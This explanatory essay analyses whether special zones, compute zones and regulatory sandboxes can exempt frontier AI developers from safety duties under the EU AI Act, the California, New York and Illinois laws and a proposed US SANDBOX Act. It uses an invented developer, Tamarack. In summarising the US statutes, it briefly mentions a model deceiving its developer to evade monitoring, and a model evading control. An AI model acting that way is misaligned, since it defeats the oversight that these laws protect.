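# Whether special zones and regulatory sandboxes can exempt frontier AI work from safety obligations

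## Zones, sandboxes and the safety duties they might suspend

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and a single model may then write software, answer medical questions and find security holes in a bank's network. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that require these companies to look for severe dangers in their models and to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish a safety framework.

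Governments also compete to host the industry, and some offer lighter rules to attract it. These may apply to one company in a test programme or to many in a bounded area. It is hard to say whether either arrangement can lift the new safety duties, partly because people who argue about "AI zones" often mean different rules. Planning and energy rules determine whether a data centre can be built on a given site and when it gets electricity. Product rules govern what an AI system does in a regulated trade, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applicants. Frontier safety duties legally require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to take steps such as assessing severe risks, securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), reporting incidents or undergoing audits. A government can relax any one of these sets of rules without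 changing the others.

### Sandboxes, economic zones and compute zones

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited programme in which a named participant tests a product with guidance from regulators and sometimes relief from rules. The idea comes from finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened its sandbox in 2016 so that companies could try new services on a limited number of real customers. Financial regulators in dozens of countries copied it, and sandboxes later spread to energy, transport, health and AI.

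A special economic zone is a bounded area where a state applies different tax, customs, labour or regulatory rules from those in the rest of its territory. Histories of these zones usually start with the free zone Ireland set up beside Shannon airport in 1959. China opened Shenzhen and three other zones in 1980, and many poorer countries tried to repeat their growth. By 2019 the UN's trade and development body had counted almost 5,400 zones in 147 economies. Most offer little beyond customs and tax relief, but a few go much further. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, has its own civil and commercial law and its own courts.

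A compute zone is an area designated for large AI data centres, usually with faster permits and help with power supply. It is the newest of these forms. The British government named its first "AI Growth Zone", at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025. A compute zone mostly saves developers time. Getting a grid connection two years early is valuable to a company, but the arrangement does not cover whether the company's model can help somebody make a pathogen.

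### Five kinds of relief

The word "exemption" covers arrangements of very different strength. In the weakest, the regulator only advises the participant on how it reads a rule and how the participant might satisfy it, and the duty and the penalty stay the same. Any regulator can do this under its ordinary powers.

Enforcement relief is a promise not to punish a breach, while the duty itself stays in force. Whoever decides on fines or lawsuits can give the promise, but it binds nobody else. Under California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, according to the text in the legislative archive AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025). A promise from that office would therefore remove the threat of those penalties. But the act also lets an employee who works on catastrophic risk sue if the company retaliates against them for a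 disclosure, and the Attorney General cannot stop that suit.

A waiver suspends a rule for a named party for a stated period, so during that period the party has no duty under the rule to breach. An agency can usually waive its own rules if its founding statute allows it to, but it cannot waive an act of the legislature unless the legislature has given it that power. The FCA's sandbox had this limit from the start. The FCA could give guidance, write letters promising no enforcement action, and waive or modify its own rules for a test, but it could not set aside national or international law.

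Disapplication goes beyond the agency's own rules by using a legal power to switch off or modify legislation for a defined trial, class or place. The legislature can do this directly or delegate the power to a minister within limits set in the parent act.

The strongest relief on the scale is a territory where the law never applied, so no duty has to be suspended. Within a country, only the constitution, or a legislature acting under it, can create such a territory. A company can also find one by moving abroad. This gives no relief from laws that apply across borders, as several of the frontier AI laws do.

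Preemption, the displacement of US state law by federal law, is hard to place on this scale because Congress can use it to remove a state's rule for everybody, rather than only for particular sites or participants.

### The frontier duties in force or enacted

Europe's threshold is the lowest. The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider of a model above the threshold may argue that it has no such risk. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including their capabilities and how many people use them.

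Providers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to the text of the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The same article requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a further duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

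All of this has applied since 2 August 2025, but according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026), regulators could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. For the first year, then, every provider under the European regime had something much like enforcement relief.

Whole paragraphs match across the three American acts. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Each imposes its fuller duties only on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with its affiliates', passed $500 million in the previous year. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help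 with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it finds and reduces such risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal dangers every three months, unless another schedule applies. It must publish a transparency report with each release.

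Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only those that count as "critical safety incidents". Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour limit is in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, reports that the governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026.

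Illinois has introduced a compulsory audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

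South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further criteria set by government decree to identify, assess and mitigate risks over the model's life. They must also run a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least a year, which is enforcement relief in the strict sense and applies nationwide.

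| Law | Threshold | Duties that set it apart | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or designation | Notification; adversarial testing; cybersecurity of model and infrastructure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework; incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
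| New York RAISE Act | As California | Incident reports in 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | Annual independent audit; yearly disclosure statement | As New York | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations and further criteria | Lifecycle risk management; results to the ministry | 30 million won | In force since January 2026; fines held back |

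The main civil penalties in the American acts apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no fine under the penalty sections if it fails to do so.

None of the three statutes lets its agency excuse a named developer. Instead, the agency can designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer who complies with the federal rule counts as complying with the state's. In California and New York, this substitution applies only to incident reports. Illinois extends it to the whole act, but only for a federal regime with equivalent independent audits.

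No such federal regime exists as of October 2026. The nearest candidate is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated on 4 June 2026. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the draft would write the three states' regime into federal law.

### What a duty attaches to

Whether a zone can remove a duty depends more on what triggers the duty than on how generous the zone's exemptions are. The trigger may be a site, a developer, or a model offered in a market.

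Building permits, noise limits and grid connection conditions apply to a particular site because of what stands there. The authority that controls the land can usually relax them or get the government above it to do so. Zones work well for relaxing these rules, which is why they have a long history.

California's SB 53 places its frontier AI duties on the developer, defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition doesn't mention where the training happens, so under the act's wording, a company within California's jurisdiction still has those duties if it rents computers in Texas or Abu Dhabi. How far one American state may regulate conduct in another is a constitutional question with its own case law.

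The EU AI Act's duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the Union (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the provision). According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. South Korea's act likewise covers conduct abroad that affects its domestic market or users.

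New York mixes these approaches. Its act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It does not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely in Nevada, but it applies once the company offers that model to customers in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that because developers will deploy nationwide, the three states have together set a de facto national standard.

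These frontier duties all fall on the company that holds the model, wherever it keeps the model, and none applies to a site alone. This is true even of duties that sound physical, such as guarding the weights.

New York's act exempts particular institutions rather than places. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI, or to Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions that share a publicly funded computing centre. As the act is worded, a company that rented time on Empire AI's machines would not gain an exemption, because the exemption covers the consortium, not everyone who uses its computers. California's SB 53 sets out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but does not exempt those who train models on it.

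City governments, which often sponsor zones, have even less power to grant exemptions. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. Cities in either state can speed up building permits, but they have no frontier rules to waive.

### An invented case: trained in a zone, sold in Europe

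Suppose a company called Tamarack has its headquarters in San Diego and revenue of $10 billion a year. It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations in a compute zone in another American state, whose governor has promised "freedom from AI red tape". It sells access to the model in Europe but currently has no customers in New York, Illinois or South Korea.

Tamarack gets the benefits it was promised on permits and power. It builds sooner, perhaps with lighter environmental review and a reserved share of a new power station. The rules on permits, environmental review and power all apply to the site, and the zone's government can relax its own rules.

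The zone could drop any rule its host state had made about securing the weights stored there. The California act would still require Tamarack to have a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights, and to follow it. Once the model is on sale in Europe, the AI Act's cybersecurity duty also covers the model's physical infrastructure, including a data centre in the American zone. The zone could still make compliance harder, for example by letting a landlord refuse entry to Tamarack's outside assessors.

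Tamarack's risk assessment duties do not change. It must still set its thresholds for dangerous capability, test against them and apply its mitigations, because it is a large frontier developer under Californian law wherever its chips are. If its engineers use the model inside the zone for six months before anyone else has access, the company must still send California its summaries of the risks from internal use. It would also have 15 days to report any accident in those months that met the definition of a critical safety incident.

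California's SB 53 does not count it as deployment when a developer gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Tamarack therefore would not need a sandbox to exempt a supervised trial of that sort from the act's transparency report. Its sale to European customers does trigger the report, because the act's definition of deployment has no geographical limit.

European law applies later. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the annotated text in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* shows. Most of Tamarack's European duties therefore do not begin while it is only experimenting. The notification duty is less clear, because a provider has two weeks to notify once it knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training, and this is hard to reconcile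 with the exclusion. After release, all the duties apply, including the duty to assess systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, so Tamarack would have to account in Brussels for what it did in the zone.

Selling through a European partner would not obviously help Tamarack, because it would still have made the model available on the Union market when it supplied the partner. The partner might also become a provider if it altered the model heavily. Freshfields reports that the Commission presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

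Tamarack's lawyers would give most weight to the law that sets fines by turnover. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, whereas three per cent of Tamarack's turnover is $300 million. Even if the zone's sponsors persuaded California not to enforce its law, the larger liability would remain, and no American governor or legislature can waive it.

The audit is the only major duty Tamarack does not yet face, because of the customers it has chosen. If it started selling in Illinois, it would have to file a disclosure statement there from January 2027 and pay for an annual audit from 2028. Selling in New York would similarly make it subject to the RAISE Act.

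The zone would matter more only if the facts changed considerably. One possibility is a zone on federal land. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If Tamarack's agreement with a federal agency forbade it to disclose certain incidents, the contract would override the Californian duty to report them, but only to the extent of the conflict. New York's act has no such clause. Tamarack could also move all its staff and its legal home from California to a foreign zone with no frontier law, and sell nothing in Europe, South Korea or the three states. Most of the duties would then no longer apply, but Tamarack would also lose most of the customers who were going to pay for the training run.

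## The European Union's sandboxes: supervised testing without fines

The AI Act, which would apply to Tamarack once its model went on sale in Europe, also requires every EU country to run or share a regulatory sandbox. Lawmakers had in mind companies making AI systems that the act classes as "high-risk", such as software that ranks job applicants or triages emergency patients. These companies must show that a system meets a list of requirements before they sell it, and a sandbox lets them work through those requirements with the regulator first.

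Only Spain had a sandbox running at the last count, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service. It opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk systems. Five other countries were building sandboxes, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not made their plans known, which leaves one of the 27 member states unaccounted for. The count comes from *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin. She collected her data in June 2025, so the figures may miss sandboxes that have opened since.

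No country has missed the deadline yet. It was originally 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments signed on 8 July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

### From application to exit report

Article 57, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets out how a sandbox works. Article 58 leaves the detail to an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and that binds every member state. The Commission's staff published a draft in December 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, commented on a draft in March 2026 (EDPS 2026). Marcelin's briefing a month later describes the act as not yet adopted, so the details may change.

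The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) lets any company that makes or plans to make an AI system apply for a sandbox. The system must not be on the market yet, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. The authority considers why the applicant needs the sandbox, what regulators could learn, whether the public would benefit, and how mature and novel the project is. It must answer within three months, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. A company with no office in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who can be held liable.

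The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It specifies the system, the aims of the test, an end date and the legal requirements they will examine. If the risks call for it, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Both sides can agree to change the plan later. A company that departs from it loses its protection against fines.

During the test, the authority supervises and guides the company, helping it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and find out whether its countermeasures work. The test may involve real users if the plan provides for it. When the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part in the supervision.

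Under Article 57(11), the company must adequately mitigate any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during a test. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority may, but need not, temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation. If it does, it must inform the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The draft adds breach of the plan as a ground for suspension.

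At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. On request, it gives the company written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The company can show these documents to the bodies that certify high-risk systems and to the national authorities that police products on sale, and both must take them "positively into account". The documents are not a certificate, and under the draft, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption that the system conforms to the act. Ahern reports that Luxembourg has described its planned sandbox in the same terms.

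### What paragraph 12 takes away

Under paragraph 12, if participants keep to the plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, "no administrative fines shall be imposed by the authorities for infringements of this Regulation". They remain liable, under ordinary liability law, for damage that the experiment causes to third parties.

Suppose a company tests triage software in an emergency ward. The plan requires a nurse to check every ranking, and the authority has advised that the company's training data are good enough. But the data include too few elderly patients, and an elderly patient in the ward waits too long and suffers harm. If the company followed the plan and the advice, no authority can fine it under the act. The patient can still sue, and the authority can still demand changes or stop the test. If the company had quietly dropped the nurse's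 check, it would also face a fine.

Paragraph 12 limits enforcement rather than waiving the act's obligations, since a waiver would leave no infringement to excuse from fines. Ahern also considers it the "better view" that the act still applies inside a sandbox, because paragraph 12 removes the fines for a breach and not the breach itself. Paragraph 11 supports this reading because it preserves all the supervisory and corrective powers of the authorities that run the sandbox.

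She also concedes that the act could be clearer. Many of its duties begin only when a company puts a system on the market or into service. Sandbox participants usually have not done so yet, so those duties plausibly do not apply to them. However, the duties would not apply to a company testing the same system privately in its own laboratory either, so joining the sandbox makes no difference to them.

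Paragraph 12 is firmer than the usual promise not to enforce, which a regulator or a new government can normally withdraw. The immunity is in the statute, so a company that has met the conditions can rely on it in court. But it covers only administrative fines. Regulators can still order a company to correct a system, and people can still claim compensation.

Article 59 comes closer to a true exemption, but it applies to data protection law and does not affect safety duties. It lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if they are developing a system in the public interest, in fields such as health, energy or transport safety, and meet a long list of conditions. This reuse might otherwise be unlawful, so the article changes the duty itself. Ahern calls it a very limited exception and reports that companies are expected to find it burdensome to use.

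The EU could have gone further, as it has proposed to do in other fields. Ahern points to the Commission's plan for medicines, under which a sandbox could provide a temporary, adapted set of rules, and to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which argued for relaxing rules during tests of clean technology. She explains the difference by arguing that relaxation makes sense while lawmakers are still working out what the rules should be. For AI, they have already written a dedicated law, and the sandbox exists to help companies apply it. She still finds the EU's approach inconsistent across fields and thinks each departure needs a public justification.

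### Whether the relief reaches frontier duties

The act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product built around one, with an interface and usually an intended use. Article 57 sandboxes are for "innovative AI systems", but the frontier duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Different authorities enforce the two sets of rules. National regulators supervise most high-risk systems and can fine their makers under Article 99. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models under Article 88, and it imposes fines under Article 101. A Spanish or Irish sandbox authority therefore cannot enforce the frontier duties or decide the fines for breaching them. The draft implementing act also makes participants responsible for complying with any Union legislation that the sandbox does not supervise. If Tamarack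 tested a product in a national sandbox but failed to assess systemic risk, the sandbox authority's guidance would be a poor defence against the Commission.

The Omnibus, however, allows the AI Office to set up its own EU-level sandbox under a new paragraph 3a of Article 57. The office does not have to do so, and the EUR-Lex text sets no date. The Commission originally proposed one from 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS.

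This sandbox would serve only the systems that the AI Office supervises under the amended Article 75. The largest category is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another in its corporate group, developed. This category includes the main products of most frontier developers. The Omnibus leaves several kinds of system in this category to national authorities, including those in regulated products such as medical devices, those that help run critical infrastructure, and those that police forces or banks provide. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

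Suppose Tamarack builds a recruitment assistant on its own model. The assistant is a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision, so the EU-level sandbox would be the natural place to test it. National authorities can still run sandboxes for systems they supervise, and the preamble to the Omnibus lists avoiding overlap as an aim. If this means that national sandboxes cannot take the assistant, Tamarack would have no sandbox to test it in until the AI Office opened one, and even then smaller companies would have priority.

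Once in the sandbox, Tamarack would take advice from the AI Office, which also enforces its frontier duties. Tamarack could argue from the wording of paragraph 12 that if it followed the office's guidance in good faith, the Commission could not fine it over the model either. Paragraph 12's immunity covers infringements of "this Regulation", not only its rules on systems, and the duties on models are part of the same regulation. The immunity rules out fines by "the authorities", which could include the Commission, and paragraph 3a substitutes the AI Office for national authorities where relevant.

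The argument is weak, though the text does not expressly exclude it. The AI Office can admit only AI systems, not models, to this sandbox, and the plan is an agreement about testing a system. The Omnibus gave the office a separate power to fine the makers of the systems it supervises, and paragraph 12 can naturally be read as applying to that power. The Omnibus did not amend Article 101, which contains no exception for sandboxes. And following good advice about bias in a recruitment tool is no reason to exempt a company from fines for, say, careless storage of its model weights.

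Even if the argument succeeded, Tamarack would still have the duties. The Commission could demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Paragraph 12 mentions only fines, which the Omnibus distinguishes from periodic penalty payments. These payments build up until a company obeys an order and, for systems under the AI Office's supervision, can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

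Paragraph 12 is also unclear about who is protected from fines, which matters most for established companies. Its sentence on liability refers to "providers and prospective providers", but its sentence on fines refers only to prospective providers. The protection plainly covers a start-up with an unreleased product, but it may not cover a company that brings back a product already on sale to modify it, as the draft allows.

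The more serious loophole for a frontier developer is that a sandbox trial might postpone its duties. Under the act's definition of real-world testing, a test does not put a *system* on the market if the company meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. The act has no matching provision for the *model* inside it. Suppose Tamarack runs a sandbox trial with European employers, using a model it has not yet released. A model can reach the market without payment, as Freshfields points out, so the Commission might say that the trial released the model and triggered the frontier duties. Tamarack would reply that a model cannot be on the market if the only product containing it is not. The act does not resolve this. If Tamarack were right, the delay could last as long as the trial, and the draft sets no maximum length, requiring only that the duration be proportionate to the project and the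 authority's capacity.

### Research, testing and models that stay inside the company

A company can experiment without a sandbox and still be exempt from most of the act, because Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. The Omnibus left both unchanged.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" rules out a frontier model that its developer means to sell, however much science goes into it. A model built only to run experiments in a company's own laboratory might qualify, since the exclusion is not limited to universities. It would stop qualifying if the company also used it to write code for customers or answer their questions.

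Article 2(8) is more useful to a commercial developer. It excludes from the Act research, testing and development on any system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion covers training runs, internal evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards. Other EU law, including data protection and copyright rules, still applies.

This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer can have its own staff attack an unreleased system in a simulated environment, but it cannot use the exclusion to test the system on a few thousand members of the public. Article 60 allows such tests outside a sandbox if the system is high-risk. The company must get the national authority's approval for its test plan, limit the test to six months with one possible extension, and in most cases obtain participants' informed consent. Article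 60 originally applied to the act's list of sensitive uses, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in a range of regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a also lets member states authorise similar tests for products under separate sectoral regimes, including vehicles, aircraft and now machinery.

Article 60 does not cover a general chatbot that is not high-risk. Its developer would need a place in a sandbox to test it with outsiders without the trial counting as a release under the act. A public "beta" version ordinarily counts as a product on the market.

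The act's effect is less clear when a company uses a powerful model internally for a long time. Suppose Tamarack has an office in Dublin, where engineers use an unreleased model every day to write the company's software and run its experiments. The act's definition of putting a *system* into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the Union, so Tamarack can no longer say it is only testing the system. But the frontier duties apply to the *model* and depend on the provider placing it on the market, and Tamarack has not sold it to anyone.

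Recital 97, part of the act's preamble, would free a company from the duties on models when it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests lawmakers did not want internal use to exempt the most capable models. However, a recital helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and the articles refer to the market. If Tamarack never released the model, it would have a respectable argument that the frontier duties had never begun.

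This gap in the act's general scope is wider than any exemption in the sandbox provisions, and a company doesn't need an authority's permission to use it. The three American laws come closer to closing it because their duties on large developers cover internal use. In Europe, the main constraint on a company in this position is commercial. A model that cost billions to train will usually reach customers in some form, and the frontier duties then apply.

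### Breaches of other laws

The last sentence of paragraph 12 extends the immunity to other EU and national laws. If the authority responsible for such a law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance, no administrative fines apply under that law. For a company that handles personal data, this may be worth more than immunity from fines under the AI Act, because fines under the General Data Protection Regulation can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

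This immunity is troubling because the people whose data a company misuses lose the deterrent of a fine, though they had no part in the plan or the guidance. A data protection authority may also hesitate to help with a sandbox if doing so means giving up its strongest sanction. The drafting is loose as well. The sentence on the AI Act makes immunity depend on following the guidance in good faith, but the sentence on other laws requires only that the authority was involved and gave guidance. Read alone, the second sentence would protect a company that ignored the guidance. A court would probably read the two sentences together, since the alternative is absurd, but lawmakers could have repeated the condition.

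Ahern, citing a 2024 work by Genicot, also warns of "mission confusion" if sandbox authorities treat innovation as a goal in itself rather than concentrating on compliance. The risk is greater when the same officials write the advice that protects participants from fines. An authority that wants its sandbox to succeed has some reason to give advice that participants will like.

The damage is limited because an authority that takes no part in the supervision can still impose fines, so a company cannot gain immunity from, say, consumer law by inviting only the privacy regulator. Companies can also still face compensation claims and corrective orders under the other laws, as they can under the AI Act. The sentence offers little protection from frontier AI duties in California or New York, because those duties are neither Union law nor the national law of a member state.

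### Shopping for a lenient sandbox

Ahern worries most that 27 countries will run their sandboxes differently. The act gives them broad aims and few instructions. Some authorities will have large budgets and technical staff, while others will be learning as they go. Governments also have a reason to compete, because an attractive sandbox may draw AI companies to their country. She argues that if authorities interpret the same requirement differently, companies will "play sandbox arbitrage" and pick the sandbox that suits them. Marcelin also reports the danger that providers will deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes.

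No national authority can waive the act, so authorities would differ in the advice they give. One might accept a brief daily check as adequate human oversight of a triage system, while another might insist on a trained person for every decision. A company that followed the more lenient advice would be safe from fines during the test and would leave with an exit report that authorities in the stricter country must take positively into account. A lenient reading in one country could therefore influence what is sold across the Union.

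This fear is in some tension with Ahern's doubt that companies will want to join sandboxes at all, since sandboxes cannot relax rules or certify a product and may expose confidential information. If a sandbox offers so little, few companies will cross a border to find a softer one. They might still move for quicker decisions or free computing power, which Ahern mentions as ways for a country to stand out, but neither weakens a safety rule. Her survey found one sandbox running, so nobody could yet check whether arbitrage would happen.

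The EU's main response is the common implementing act. Under Article 58, the act is meant to prevent fragmentation, and the Omnibus widened it to cover governance and coordination between national and EU levels. The draft would set the same eligibility test, minimum plan contents and exit report rules for every national sandbox, which would remove much of their room to compete on procedure. It would do less to make their advice consistent, because it contains no common answer to questions such as how much human oversight is enough. It also predates paragraph 3a and does not list the AI Office's sandbox among those to which its rules fully apply.

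Coordination through the AI Board, where the member states are represented, is meant to deal with the substance. National authorities must cooperate within the Board and send it annual reports that cover incidents and lessons learned. The Board can issue templates and guidance, which authorities would have to take into account under the draft. One of its sub-groups has been helping the Commission write the common rules, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. But under Article 57(8), the Board and the Commission can read an exit report only if the company agrees. A company that has received unusually generous advice has the most reason to refuse, so the Board may have to detect lenient sandboxes from annual summaries written by the authorities that gave the advice.

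On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. A recommendation does not bind member states, so it could spread good practice among willing authorities but could not stop a government from attracting companies with easy terms.

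Ahern wants the Commission and the Board to lead a decentralised network more firmly, not to replace it with a single central sandbox. For frontier developers, however, the Omnibus has already centralised much of the supervision. The AI Office now oversees most systems they build on their own models, and the Commission already oversaw the models themselves. Tamarack could look for the most lenient national sandbox for an AI component in a medical device, but it would find no national authority with the power to relax frontier duties.

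## Waivers of federal rules in the United States: the SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), a bill in the United States Senate, would let companies ask for waivers of particular federal rules. This goes further than the European sandboxes, where companies must still obey the AI Act, although the authorities cannot fine them for honest mistakes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on 10 September 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme for every federal agency.

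Congress has not passed the bill. In May 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2750* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the committee Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cruz can reintroduce the bill, but he will no longer chair the committee that decides whether it advances.

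The idea has support outside Cruz's office. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for sandboxes, run by regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, in which companies could quickly test AI tools. The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 also asked Congress for sandboxes, along with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Title V of the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, contains a smaller AI sandbox. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) objects that firms could seek exemptions under that provision merely by declaring themselves small businesses with an innovative technology. Cruz's bill differs from the Action Plan mainly in letting the White House, instead of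 the regulator, make the final decision.

### Which provisions a company could escape

The bill allows waivers of "covered provisions", which, according to the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), are federal agencies' rules and related guidance, bulletins and lists of frequently asked questions. These include rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, but not statutes, so a waiver could suspend the regulation that implements an act of Congress while the act itself stayed in force. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) adds that the programme could not rescind state laws or alter consumers' rights to sue.

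Lenders must explain why they have turned down an application for credit, and the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax this requirement because some AI models are hard to interpret. Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer from San Diego, starts a lending business and gets a waiver of the regulation on these explanations. Tamarack would not have to follow the regulator's detailed requirements for the notice, but it would still owe rejected borrowers a statement of specific reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles them to one.

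The bill would have more effect where the details of an obligation appear only in agency documents. Kraus reports that the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. No statute repeats that guidance line by line, so a waiver would free a bank from most of it.

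Crimes defined by statute would remain crimes. But some agency rules carry criminal penalties, and a company that followed the terms of its waiver would be protected from both criminal and civil enforcement of the waived rules. Consumers would keep any existing right to seek actual damages or an equitable remedy, such as an injunction. The bill does not guarantee the same for punitive damages, or for suits by workers and competitors.

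The law firm Steptoe describes the programme as, in effect, government-wide enforcement discretion, which would make it relief from enforcement rather than a true waiver. The Act's text supports both readings. It uses the word "waiver" throughout, but it forbids agencies to penalise "a violation" of a waived rule while the waiver is in effect, which suggests that violations could still occur. The difference would matter to a company after its waiver expired. An agency that had only lost its power to punish might then try to recover penalties for violations during the waiver period, whereas there would be no violations to punish if the rule had not applied during that time.

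### From application to waiver

Companies of any size could apply, so the programme would be open to frontier developers. An applicant would have to be subject to federal jurisdiction. It would also need a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or have to promise to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It would have to disclose any criminal convictions of its directors and senior managers.

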